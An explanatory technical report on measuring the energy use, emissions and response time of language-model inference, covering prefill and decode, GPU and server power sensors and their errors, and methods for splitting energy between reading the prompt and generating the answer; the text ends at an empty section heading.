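# Measuring the energy, emissions and response time of language-model inference

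## What happens when a language model answers, and what is being measured?

Inference means running a trained language model to answer requests. This happens mostly on servers in data centres, where graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips do nearly all the arithmetic. The servers use electricity while the model processes the prompt and generates the answer. This report covers three quantities for each answer: the energy used, the greenhouse gases that power stations emit to supply that energy, and the time the user waits. Instruments can measure the energy and time, but emissions have to be calculated because the gases are released at power stations rather than at the server.

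The energy a language model uses to answer varies widely with the task. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a range of models on the same type of GPU, each in its most efficient configuration. Ordinary conversation used 184 joules per response on average, while graduate-level science questions, which the models reasoned through at length, used 4,625. Most of that difference comes from how a server produces text.

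### From prompt to answer

A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, units of text often shorter than a word. Tokenizers differ between models, so the same sentence can be nine tokens for one model and twelve for another. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft vocabulary for the field, therefore requires testers to name the tokenizer behind any tokens-per-second figure.

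The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The server picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Some intermediate results for each token, called its "keys" and "values", stay the same when later tokens arrive. Servers keep these in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole sequence again for every new token. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that the cache reduces the work of generating *n* tokens from the order of *n*² to *n* in the feed-forward layers, and from *n*³ to *n*² in attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones.

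The KV cache divides the work into two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, fills the cache and produces the first output token. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time. Each decode step takes the newest token, adds its keys and values to the cache, and reads the cache to produce the next token. A 500-token answer needs one prefill and 499 decode steps. Operators often run the two phases on different servers (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

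Reasoning models generate a long run of "thought" tokens before the answer. The server produces these through the same decode steps as any other tokens, so they use energy whether or not the user sees them.

### Arithmetic, memory traffic and batches

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory and calculate with them. It can do both at once, so the slower activity determines the total time. The textbook chapter works through the example of Google's TPU v5e, an accelerator that can perform about 1.97 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and read about 8.2 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, a ratio of about 240 operations per byte. If the software performs fewer operations than that for each byte it fetches, part of the arithmetic hardware stands idle.

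Most of a model's work consists of multiplying token data by large matrices of weights, the numbers fixed by training. Multiplying *B* tokens by a *D* × *F* weight matrix takes 2*BDF* operations. At two bytes per weight, the chip moves roughly 2*DF* bytes, provided *B* is small compared with *D* and *F*, so it performs about *B* operations per byte. A prompt of a few hundred tokens therefore keeps the arithmetic units busy on its own, and prefill is usually compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic limits its speed. A decode step for a single request processes only one token, so the chip performs about one operation per byte when it could perform 240. Decode is therefore memory-bound, meaning that the time spent fetching weights limits its speed.

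Servers batch requests by running their decode steps together, so that each reading of the model's weights serves all of them. The batch size is the number of requests in a step. A server is in saturated serving when it has enough waiting requests to stay at its full usable batch size.

Batching does not reduce the KV cache reads each request needs, because every request has its own cache. The chip must read all the caches at every decode step, so attention stays near one operation per byte at any batch size. The caches also take up memory. Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023, needs 26 GB for its weights and 6.7 GB for the cache of one 8,192-token sequence, so the caches for four such sequences take more memory than the weights. Many later models have smaller caches, but memory still limits batch size.

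Larger batches make each user wait longer for each token. The same chapter estimates the shortest possible decode step for a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of context per request. The step takes about 2.5 milliseconds at a batch size of 4 and about 21 milliseconds at 256. Total output rises from roughly 1,600 to 12,000 tokens per second, while each user waits about eight times as long for the next token. Real servers are slower than these theoretical bounds.

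### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity at a given moment, in watts. Energy is what it uses over a period. One watt is one joule per second, so a device drawing one watt for an hour uses 3,600 joules, or one watt-hour (Wh). The example in EIA's *Measuring electricity*, a page by the US Energy Information Administration, is a 40-watt bulb: five hours of light take 200 Wh. When power varies, as it does on a GPU, energy is the sum of many short readings, each multiplied by the time it covers:

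energy = sum of (power × time interval)

Prefill and decode show why the two quantities need separate names. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU with a maximum rating of 600 W. They gave it four requests at a time, each with a 2,048-token prompt. The GPU drew about 559 W when the model produced one token per request, so that prefill made up most of the work, and averaged 273 W when the model produced 128 tokens per request.

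Decode used more energy than prefill, despite drawing less power, because it lasted much longer. With 16 requests and the same prompt length, the batch used 1,028 J to produce one token per request and 11,455 J to produce 512. Generation after the first token therefore accounted for 91% of the total. The team used a plain research runtime rather than a production serving engine, so the absolute energy figures would differ in a commercial setting.

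Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, found a still wider gap per token. On an older NVIDIA A100 running the vLLM serving engine, one output token used 750 to 850 times the energy of one input token. But they ran one request at a time, which is the worst case for decode because each read of the weights produced only one token.

Inference energy is usually summarized as energy per token, the measured energy divided by the number of tokens. Only output tokens are normally counted, even when the measured energy includes prefill. Chung and colleagues measure GPU energy while a server runs steadily at its full batch size, then divide it by the number of tokens generated in that period. For Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, on one NVIDIA B200, they obtained 0.151 J per token in conversation and 0.312 J on the science questions. Energy per response differed much more, 95 J against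 2,192 J, because the science answers were also longer, averaging 7,035 tokens against 627 in conversation.

Energy per token can fall while total energy rises. In one of Vellaisamy and colleagues' runs, with Llama-3.2-1B and 16 requests of about 4,000 prompt tokens each, lengthening the answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut energy per token from 7.46 to 0.72 J but raised the energy of the whole batch from 1.19 to 5.93 kJ. Energy per token fell only because the longer answers spread the fixed energy of reading the prompts over more tokens.

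### Response time and throughput

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first output token. It includes prefill, network delay and any time spent in a queue. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) points out that a request that waits behind other work has a long time to first token even if the engine then processes it quickly. This delay is therefore a poor measure of prefill on a busy server.

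Inter-token latency is the time between two successive output tokens of one answer. Together the two give the total response time for an answer of *N* tokens:

total response time = time to first token + (*N* − 1) × average inter-token latency

Throughput is the number of tokens the server generates per second for all users together, and it is easily confused with the speed one user sees. As more requests arrive at once, throughput rises until the GPU reaches its limit, while each user's stream slows down. How much this slowdown matters depends on the use. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) puts typical reading speed at about six tokens per second. A person reading the answer as it appears gains little from a faster stream, but a program waiting for a complete piece of code gains from every extra token per second.

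Metric names and formulas vary between tools. NVIDIA's *Metrics*, the documentation for its benchmarking software, defines inter-token latency as an average over the answer, excluding the first token, while other tools include it. Gaikwad uses "inter-token latency" for the individual gaps between tokens, measured at the server, and calls the average "time per output token". Two benchmarks can therefore correctly report different latencies for the same run.

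### From electricity to emissions

A data centre uses electricity for cooling and power conversion as well as for computing. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy divided by the energy of its computing equipment. The emission factor is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, a unit that converts other gases to the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. Two multiplications lead from the server to the atmosphere:

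facility energy = equipment energy × PUE

emissions = facility energy × emission factor

Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an industry average PUE of 1.52, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight, and says that new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that electricity generation worldwide emitted an average of 435 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and expects this to fall to 360 g in 2030.

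### An invented example

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. A GPU draws a steady 600 W while it serves 30 requests at once and generates 1,500 tokens per second in total. One of the answers is 500 tokens long. The data centre has a PUE of 1.2, and its electricity has an emission factor of 400 g/kWh.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token | 600 W ÷ 1,500 tokens per second | 0.4 J |
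| Speed of one answer | 1,500 tokens per second ÷ 30 requests | 50 tokens per second |
| Generation time | 500 tokens ÷ 50 tokens per second | 10 s |
| GPU energy of the answer | 500 tokens × 0.4 J | 200 J (0.056 Wh) |
| Facility energy | 200 J × 1.2 | 240 J (0.067 Wh) |
| Emissions | 0.067 Wh × 400 g/kWh | about 0.027 g CO2 equivalent |

The GPU used 6,000 J during those ten seconds, and the answer's share is one thirtieth. Multiplying 600 W by the response time without accounting for the other 29 requests would overstate the answer's energy thirtyfold. The figure of 0.4 J per token is realistic, since Chung and colleagues measured about that much for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on four B200 GPUs.

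The final 0.027 g depends on six choices that can't be seen in the number itself. One is the instrument used to measure the 600 W, which has to be a meter or a sensor on the chip, and sensors have errors. Another is how to treat the phases. The example spreads all the energy evenly over output tokens, so a one-line question and a 50-page document both come to 200 J if the answers are equally long. Phase isolation, which means measuring or calculating prefill and decode separately, would show the difference between them.

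The batch size of 30 matters as much as the 600 W, because with fewer requests the GPU would generate fewer tokens per second without a matching fall in power. Both numbers are for one GPU running one model, so applying the result to another machine requires some form of hardware normalisation, a procedure that makes energy results from different hardware comparable.

Another choice is the measurement boundary, which determines which equipment's energy counts. The example applies a PUE to the GPU's energy alone, although PUE relates to all the computing equipment, including processors, memory and fans. Chung and colleagues put the accelerators' share of data-centre power at 50 to 70%. On that basis, 200 J at the GPU would mean 286 to 400 J for the facility, well above the 240 J in the table. The last choice is the emission factor, which can describe a country's yearly average, the grid at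 a particular hour or the electricity a company has contracted to buy. The same 240 J gives a different number of grams of emissions for each.

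## How is a GPU's electricity use measured, and how accurate are the readings?

Most energy figures for language models come from a sensor on the GPU itself, which anyone with access to the server can read through software for free. The sensor may misstate the GPU's own power, though careful practice can reduce this error to about 5%. Even a careful reading leaves out the power used by the processor, fans and other equipment that the GPU needs to work.

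### Reading power from the GPU

A graphics card has small resistors, or shunts, in its supply lines. The voltage across a shunt gives the current, and the current multiplied by the supply voltage gives the power. NVIDIA's driver passes the result to other software through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). The command-line program nvidia-smi prints the same values, but restarting it for every reading takes time, so Vellaisamy and colleagues called NVML directly. On an ordinary plug-in card, the reading covers the whole board, including the GPU's memory.

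To turn power into energy, a program polls the sensor, which means that it requests the power again and again and notes the time of each reading. *Energy Measurement*, the documentation of a tool for measuring inference energy, describes polling every 100 milliseconds and combining the readings by the trapezoid rule:

energy = sum of (*P*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ₊₁) / 2 × (*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ)

Here *P*ᵢ is the power in watts at time *t*ᵢ in seconds. The rule assumes that power changes in a straight line between readings. If a program reads 200, 500, 600, 600 and 300 W at intervals of 0.1 seconds, the four neighbouring pairs average 350, 550, 600 and 450 W. They contribute 35, 55, 60 and 45 J, for a total of 195 J over 0.4 seconds.

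The energy total is only as accurate as the power readings added up to get it, and a reading is often an average over time rather than the power at that moment. According to NVIDIA's documentation, cited in *On the energy efficiency of sparse matrix computations on multi-GPU clusters* (2025), the standard power value on most GPUs since the Ampere generation of 2020 is an average over one second. The main exception is the chip in the A100.

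A one-second power average can understate the energy used by short work. For example, a hypothetical GPU idles at 100 W, runs at 600 W for half a second and then idles again. The work takes 300 J, but the average rises steadily from 100 W to only 350 W by the time the work ends, and integrating it over that half second gives 112.5 J. Later readings include the missing energy. If the program keeps polling for one more second, the measured energy above idle over the full 1.5 seconds is 250 J, and adding the 50 J of idle energy used during the work gives 300 J.

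### The energy counter

NVIDIA GPUs since the Volta generation of 2017 also have a counter that records the energy used, in millijoules, since the driver last loaded. A program reads the counter before and after a task and subtracts to find the energy used in between. Zeus, an open-source measurement library, uses this method, which adds a few milliseconds per measurement, according to the PyTorch project.

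Researchers give conflicting advice about the counter. Vellaisamy and colleagues relied mainly on it because power averaged over a second is too coarse to measure a short decode run, and they used power readings taken every 50 milliseconds only as a check. *Investigating the Impact of Measurement Frequency on Energy Readings* (2026), a summary of workshop research from MUC.DAI, a centre at Munich's university of applied sciences, recommends integrating power instead unless someone has validated the counter. The team found that the counter often returned an old value when read at intervals below 100 milliseconds, and that its behaviour differed between platforms.

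The length of the measurement explains most of this disagreement. At 600 W, a counter that lags by 100 milliseconds is 60 J behind. That error is 30% of the energy for a single 200 J answer, but only about 0.2% of the 36,000 J used in a one-minute run. Without further work, neither instrument is reliable for measurements much shorter than a second.

If a GPU's energy counter runs at the wrong rate, a longer run doesn't reduce the percentage error. In *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that an RTX 6000 Ada card idling at 32 W should have used 160 J in five seconds, but the counter rose by only 70 to 100 J. A second user found that the counter recorded less energy the more often they polled the power. These are informal reports about idle cards, but comparing the counter with power readings integrated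 over one minute would expose such a fault on any machine.

### Processor counters and software packages

Intel processors have their own energy counters, called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), which cover the processor package and, on some servers, the main memory. MUC.DAI found the readings stable at intervals of 10 milliseconds or longer, while reading them more than a thousand times a second mostly added overhead. According to *HPC HW POWER MONITORING*, a set of course materials, the counters overflow and restart from zero every 60 to 100 seconds, so a program that reads them only at the start and end of a ten-minute run gets a meaningless number.

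The evidence on RAPL's accuracy is mixed. The course materials put the typical error at 5 to 10% against an external meter. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a 99% correlation with power at the wall on Intel processors, but reports finding no such evidence for AMD's. Correlation is a weak test of accuracy, because a counter that always read 20% low would also correlate perfectly. In *TOOLING MORE TOOLS*, a talk on measuring power at a computer's internal supply lines, Huo (2026) reports that RAPL reads low by amounts that vary with the processor generation and the instructions it runs. A single correction factor therefore wouldn't fix the readings.

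Software packages save users from handling these interfaces directly. Zeus measures the energy used by a section of a program that the user marks. CodeCarbon polls the GPU and processor at intervals while a program runs, and estimates emissions from the energy used. Both rely on the manufacturers' sensors, so neither can be more accurate than those sensors.

Monitoring software can slightly increase the energy use it is meant to measure. *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026) examined tools that read RAPL, including CodeCarbon, and found that they typically open files, read the counters, do calculations and close the files again at every sample. This work occupies the processor during the measurement and adds to both running time and energy use. Storing the raw values and doing the calculations afterwards avoids part of this overhead.

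### Meters outside the GPU

Many servers contain a small management controller that monitors the machine's health. Software can read the whole server's power from this controller, usually about once a second, through a standard interface called the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI). A meter between the plug and the socket can measure power without relying on the server's sensors or software. Engineers can also place a meter inside the machine, between the power supply and each component. But *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that external meters need dedicated equipment and are hard to install across a large cluster.

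| Instrument | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GPU sensor and counter | On a plug-in NVIDIA card, the whole board with its memory | Processor, main memory, fans, power-supply losses |
| RAPL | Processor; on some servers, main memory | GPU, drives, fans, power-supply losses |
| IPMI | Whole server, often with separate readings for some parts | Cooling and power distribution in the building |
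| Internal meter | Each component whose supply lines pass through it | Power-supply losses |
| Wall meter | Everything behind the plug | Any breakdown by component |

What a GPU power reading covers depends on the manufacturer. ESAIL, an energy-efficiency laboratory at Heidelberg University, compared the sensor of an AMD Radeon RX 7900 GRE with an internal meter accurate to about 3%. The sensor read about 20 W lower. Over a training run, the difference in energy was 11.7% for one image model and 15.9% for another that used memory more heavily. ESAIL attributes the difference to the sensor measuring the chip while the meter measures the whole board, including losses in the voltage regulators. If so, the sensor may be quite accurate for the chip alone. NVIDIA's *gpu telemetry with ai perf*, part of the documentation for its benchmarking software, warns against comparing AMD and NVIDIA readings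 without first checking what each one means.

Readings can also cover different hardware on products from the same manufacturer. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran the same models on several NVIDIA machines, including the GB10, a desktop chip that combines a processor and GPU. The GB10's GPU reading leaves out the memory, which on a plug-in card is part of the board. By that reading, the GB10 used 0.61 times the energy of an RTX PRO 6000 card for the same work. When they counted the whole GB10 package, the ratio rose to 1.03, so the apparent 39% saving came from leaving out the rest of the package.

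### Tests on more than 70 GPUs

Yang, Adamek and Armour ran the most thorough test of NVIDIA's power sensors in 2023 and published it in 2024. They wrote a small program that switches a GPU between high and low load at regular intervals, and ran it on more than 70 GPUs from every generation that reports power. They had physical access to about 20 of these, where they could compare the readings with an external meter in the supply lines.

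Under a steady load, most cards read within about 5% of the meter. The error was proportional to the power, although NVIDIA's documentation at the time specified a fixed error of 5 W. At 700 W, the full power of an H100, 5% is 35 W. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites a later figure of ±5% from NVIDIA's documentation. The percentage error differed even between cards of the same model, probably because their shunt resistors vary slightly in resistance. It stayed constant on each card, so comparing two programs on the same card is sound, but a 4% difference between two cards may be due entirely to variation in their resistors.

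Changing loads caused much larger errors. The sensors produced a new value at regular intervals, but on several GPUs each value covered only part of the time since the last one:

| GPU and type of reading | New value every | Time covered by each value |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| RTX 3090, "instant" | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| RTX 3090, "average" | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
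| H100, "instant" | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| GH200, GPU part | 100 ms | 20 ms |

On the A100 and H100, the sensor measured power during 25% of the running time. Suppose a GPU alternates between 50 milliseconds at 600 W and 50 milliseconds at 100 W, so its true average is 350 W. The program records 600 W if every 25-millisecond sample falls within the busy half, and 100 W if every sample falls within the idle half. Users cannot choose which half is sampled, because the sensor's sampling cycle starts when the machine boots. On an A100 running a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the energy error reached 30%.

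The three researchers proposed a set of remedies:

- Repeat the work 32 times, or for at least five seconds.
- On GPUs with gaps in their sampling, insert eight short pauses among the repetitions, so that the samples fall on different parts of the work.
- Run four separate trials, with a random delay before each.
- Discard the readings taken while the reported power is still rising, and shift the rest earlier to match the work they describe.

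Tests of these remedies covered nine ordinary programs, using an A100 and an RTX 3090 in both of its modes. Running a program once and accepting the readings gave an average error of 39%. The remedies reduced the average error to 5%, close to the error of the cards' shunts.

Later papers sometimes attribute this improvement, about 35 percentage points, to the 25% sampling alone. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), a paper on tuning small GPU programs, is one example. But the improvement is an average that includes the RTX 3090, which has no sampling gaps, and part of it is due to the slow one-second averaging. The same paper assumes that the sampling gaps affect the energy counter too. This is a cautious assumption, because the 2023 tests examined power readings.

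For language models, the risk of error from gaps in sampling depends on the experiment. In saturated serving, the load is fairly steady and a run lasts minutes, so thousands of samples fall on all parts of the work and the errors should largely average out. A single request on an idle GPU is harder to measure because power jumps during prefill, which may last less than a tenth of a second, and then falls during decode.

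### Newer drivers and Blackwell GPUs

Driver updates can change what a reading means, so results need to be reported with the driver version. On most Ampere cards, the standard value was a one-second average until March 2023, when driver version 530 changed it to a 100-millisecond average. It later returned to a one-second average, with the 100-millisecond average available as a separate "instant" option.

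It is less clear how far the findings apply to Blackwell, the NVIDIA GPU generation after the H100's. Yang and Armour used Blackwell GPUs with driver versions 580 and 595. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, used two RTX PRO 6000 cards with driver version 610. Both teams relied on the built-in sensors, and neither reports checking the GPU readings against an external meter. An error of around 5% under steady load is reasonable to expect, since shunts still vary, but the share of running time that the Blackwell sensors cover is still unknown.

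When Yang and Armour ran the same benchmark again, the measured energy typically differed by 7%. Some of that difference comes from the models, which write different answers on each run, so the 7% doesn't reflect sensor noise alone.

Some recent hardware also complicates the choice of when to stop measuring. NVIDIA describes a feature of its GB300 systems that keeps the GPU using power for a while after work stops, then gradually reduces it, to protect the electricity grid from sudden drops in demand. Whether a measurement includes this energy depends on whether it ends with the last token or continues for a few seconds. A simpler fault appears in another forum report, *Nvidia smi driver version 570 on ubuntu 24.04 shows wrong power consumption*, where the first reading after starting the computer was 752 W.

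### Sensor error and uncounted equipment

In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) tested two common estimation tools against a wall meter. The tests ran on a workstation with one RTX 4090 GPU and an Intel i9-13900K processor. A camera photographed the meter's display before and after each run, and software read the digits. Fischer ran each of 50 models three times and averaged the results. Thirty of the models classified images, and the other 20 were language models that answered random prompts for 15 minutes.

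One of the tools, the ML Emissions Calculator, multiplies the running time by a fixed power, here 300 W for the GPU. Its error ranged from −40% to +40%. It overestimated the energy use of small models, which left the GPU partly idle, and underestimated that of large models, for which the workstation drew up to 534 W. Its estimates for medium-sized models were close only because their power happened to be near 300 W.

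CodeCarbon, which polls the real sensors, followed the differences between models much better but was consistently 20 to 30% too low. The more likely cause is that the wall meter also counts fans, drives, the motherboard and power-supply losses, which CodeCarbon cannot read. Random sensor error would not make the readings consistently low. Fischer's only meter was at the wall, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from each source.

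Luo and colleagues' measurements help to fill that in. They read the GPU counters, RAPL and IPMI together on a server with two GPUs and two large Intel processors. While a 27-billion-parameter model worked through programming tasks, the server's average power divided up as follows:

| Component | Power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 785 W | 55.9% |
| Two processors | 333 W | 23.7% |
| Main memory | 14 W | 1.0% |
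| Everything else | 274 W | 19.5% |
| Whole server | 1,406 W | 100% |

The team estimated that fans used about half of the power in "everything else", and much of the rest was lost in converting the supply to the voltages that the components need. The GPU and processor counters together covered about 80% of the server's power. Even with perfect sensors, a package that reads only those counters would have underestimated this machine's power by about 20%, which is the lower end of Fischer's range for CodeCarbon.

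Across all of Luo and colleagues' workloads, GPU readings alone missed 41 to 45% of the server's energy. This figure comes from one server with unusually powerful processors, and a machine with eight GPUs would divide its power differently. Luo and colleagues calculated "everything else" by subtraction, so any error in the GPU counters ends up in that figure. RAPL and IPMI readings of processor power agreed to within 0.6%, but they had no external meter to confirm the total.

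Fischer also ran the image models on the CPU alone, and CodeCarbon's error in joules per thousand images was more than ten times as large for nearly every model. The percentage error may not have grown as much, because a CPU takes far longer to do the same work, so a constant shortfall in watts adds up to a larger error in joules.

*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) points out that the same GPU model appears in many different servers, so others can use a GPU-only measurement even if their processors and fans differ. Cloud customers also often lack the physical access needed to attach a power meter to the server. A GPU-only measurement is usually enough to compare two language models on the same GPU, but an emissions estimate must include the whole server and the data centre's overhead.

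### Temperature

A GPU uses more energy for the same calculation when it is warm than when it is cool. Its transistors let a little current through even when they are off, and this leakage increases with temperature.

The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Engineering* (2026) reports that both the length of a measurement and the pause before it affect the result, because a chip draws more power when it is warm. A short test after a long pause measures the chip while it is still cool, and gives a lower figure than a server would show after an hour of steady traffic. When tests run in quick succession, each one begins on a warmer chip than the last. Someone who always tests setting A before setting B may therefore wrongly conclude that B is less efficient. ML.ENERGY has added a profiler to Zeus that keeps the temperature stable between measurements.

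*Optimizing CUDA like a Human* controls for temperature and several other disturbances by fixing the GPU's clock speed, warming the chip until its temperature settles, measuring in windows of about two seconds and taking the median of 30 repetitions. It then subtracts the idle power, about 77 W on an A100, and compares programs only within one session because the baseline drifts.

This works well for choosing the faster of two small programs, but two of the steps, fixing the clock speed and subtracting idle power, suit a language-model server less well. A real server changes its clock speed with load, so fixing it removes part of the behaviour under study. Subtracting idle power leaves only the extra energy caused by the work, but the operator also pays for idle power, which would be a quarter of the bill at a draw of 300 W.

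### A procedure for one measurement

The following steps suit a server with one NVIDIA GPU under a steady load.

1. Decide which equipment to count. Write this down together with the GPU model, driver version, power limit and serving software. If the result will feed an emission estimate, add a meter for the whole server.
2. Check the counter. Hold a steady load for a minute and compare the rise in the energy counter with the integrated power readings. Agreement rules out a faulty counter, but both values may come from the same shunts, and only an external meter can show that a card reads 5% low.
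3. Run the actual workload until the temperature and power stop rising, and discard these data.
4. Start the measurement once the server has reached its intended batch size, and stop before it runs out of requests. Yang and Armour cut the first 10% and last 15% of every run for this purpose. Measure for at least a minute.
5. Read the counter at both ends, and log power and temperature every 100 milliseconds in between. Count the tokens generated between the same two moments.
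6. Repeat the measurement at least four times, with equal pauses apart from a small random delay before each start. When comparing two settings, alternate between them.
7. Report the median, the spread and the idle power, and leave the idle power in the total.

The invented GPU in the earlier example used 0.4 J per token. With a sensor error of 5%, the true figure would be between about 0.38 and 0.42 J. If the GPU drew the same share of the server's power as on Luo and colleagues' machine, the whole server would use about 0.7 J per token.

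## How can the energy of reading the prompt be separated from that of generating the answer?

A GPU's sensor measures the power of the whole chip, whether the model is reading the prompt (prefill) or generating the answer (decode). To separate the energy of the two phases, researchers have to combine the power readings with something else, such as the times at which tokens appeared, a second run of a different length, or a statistical model. Long prompts have made this separation more important, because a program that works on a large codebase may read 100,000 tokens to write 500. Some recent studies find that prefill adds almost nothing to the energy of an answer, while others find that it can account for most of that energy. They disagree mainly because they tested prompts of very different lengths.

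### Matching timestamps to power samples

The most direct method is to log GPU power and the time each token appears. Energy used up to the first output token counts as prefill, and the rest counts as decode. *TokenPowerBench*, a benchmark that Niu, Zhang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, labels every power sample with the phase under way and then integrates the samples for each phase separately. It does the same for the CPUs, the memory and the whole server, with all readings on one clock, so the results show how many joules each component used in each phase.

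Timestamps can't reliably separate the phases when one is shorter than the interval between sensor updates, which is often 100 milliseconds. The sensor may then update only once, or not at all, during prefill of a short prompt. If each reading is a one-second average, some of the prefill energy is counted as decode energy. Polling faster doesn't help. When Ruf and Detyniecki requested the power of an A100 every millisecond, its sensor mostly returned the same value about a hundred times in a row.

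### Subtracting a run that stops after one token

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Understanding Efficiency*, ran each request in two versions on an H100. One run stopped after the first output token, which gave the prefill energy. The other produced the whole answer, and the difference gave the decode energy:

decode energy = energy of the full run − energy of the one-token run

For the batch of 16 requests with 2,048-token prompts that Vellaisamy and colleagues measured, this method gives 11,455 − 1,028 = 10,427 J for 511 further steps, or about 20.4 J per step and 1.3 J per token. It doesn't require timing anything within a run, so both totals can come from the energy counter, and the experimenter can repeat each run until the combined duration is long enough to measure well.

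The one-token run also includes work that is part of neither prefill nor decode, such as preparing the software to generate text. Vellaisamy and colleagues therefore call the run's energy "fixed" and treat prefill as only one part of it. Short answers also make the decode energy hard to measure precisely, because it is then a small difference between two large numbers. If the two runs use 1,000 and 1,050 J and each figure has a random error of 2%, the 50 J difference has an error of about 29 J.

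Prefix caching can invalidate the subtraction. A server with this feature keeps the KV cache of earlier prompts and reuses it when a new prompt begins with the same tokens. If the full run follows the one-token run with the same prompt, the server skips most of the prefill in the full run, and the subtraction understates the energy of decode.

### Fitting a formula to many runs

Regression can separate the energy of reading the prompt from that of generating the answer without splitting any single run. The experimenter measures total energy for many combinations of prompt length *I* and output length *O*, then finds the coefficients that best fit the totals. The simplest model is energy = *c* + *a* × *I* + *b* × *O*, where *c* is the fixed energy per run, *a* is the energy per input token and *b* is the energy per output token.

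The estimated split between reading and generation energy depends on the formula fitted to the measurements. If energy curves upwards with prompt length but the formula allows only a straight line, the error distorts the other coefficients. Vellaisamy and colleagues warn that their straight-line model holds only over the range of output lengths they measured, because later decode steps require more work as the KV cache grows.

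Intercepts are especially unreliable. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave a model 64-token prompts, varied the output length *O*, and fitted energy in joules as 1.72 × *O* − 6.48. They take the small intercept as further evidence that prefill uses little energy, but prefill cannot use −6.48 J, so the intercept mostly reflects error in the fit.

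### Leaving prefill out of the measurement

To measure only decode, a researcher can start measuring once prefill has finished. Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference*, read an A100's energy counter just before decode and again after the last token. They generated at least 200 tokens each time, which took two seconds or more, so that the counter would update many times during decode.

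This method gives no information about prefill, and if the energy counter lags, the measurement can still include some prefill energy. The team waited 20 milliseconds before each reading, but MUC.DAI found that counters returned old values for 100 milliseconds. The resulting error should be small over 200 tokens but could be serious over ten.

Yang and Armour cut the beginning and end off their measurements, but new prompts keep arriving in the part that remains, so their figure for energy per output token still includes prefill.

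### Chunked prefill and mixed batches

All four methods assume that prefill ends before decode begins. That holds for a single request but often fails on a busy server. There, processing a long prompt all at once could make every other user wait for their next token. Chunked prefill avoids this delay by splitting the prompt into pieces and processing one piece per step, alongside the next token of each answer in progress. According to *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026), mainstream serving frameworks now do this by default. *Deadline-Aware Adaptive Prefill Chunking for Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) therefore models the duration of a step as a function of the number of answers in progress and the number of prompt tokens processed alongside them.

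The energy of a mixed step, which processes prompt tokens and generates answer tokens together, can be divided between prefill and decode in more than one way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decode step for 30 answers uses 12 J alone and that processing 500 prompt tokens uses 9 J alone. Together they use 17 J instead of 21 J, because the GPU reads the model's weights once for both. Prefill's share is 5 J if we count only the energy it adds to the decode step, or 9 J if we count what it would use alone, which leaves 8 J for decode. A better sensor would not show which division is right, because the 4 J saving comes from combining the two phases.

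Steps that mix prefill and decode affect each method differently. A power sample covers both phases, so it can't be assigned to either. Subtraction may overstate the energy prefill uses in ordinary traffic, because a test made up of one-token requests has no decode steps to share the weights with. Regression can still predict total energy, but its coefficients describe only one mix of requests. And an experimenter can't exclude prefill on a server with a steady supply of new prompts, because there is never a time when all prefill is finished.

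Researchers can cleanly separate the energy of the two phases by starting all requests together in a controlled test, or by running each phase on its own GPUs. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) names DistServe and Splitwise as systems that separate the phases. Each group of GPUs then has its own energy readings, although moving the KV cache between the groups uses energy that belongs to neither phase.

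### Prompts of up to 2,000 tokens

Wang and colleagues tested short prompts on a single A100 GPU, using Qwen2.5 models. They fixed the answer at 256 tokens and lengthened the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens. The energy above idle stayed at about 440 J, varying by no more than 2%, and they concluded that prefill (reading the prompt) adds a negligible amount.

That is a fair conclusion for such prompts, but a small effect would have been hard to detect with their instruments. They polled power every 100 milliseconds, while Qwen2.5-7B, by their timing, needs about 0.031 milliseconds per prompt token, or 64 milliseconds for 2,048 tokens. Even at the A100's full 400 W, prefill would use only about 26 J, or 6% of the total, and the gaps in the A100's sampling could easily hide part of that.

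### When longer prompts make each output token more expensive

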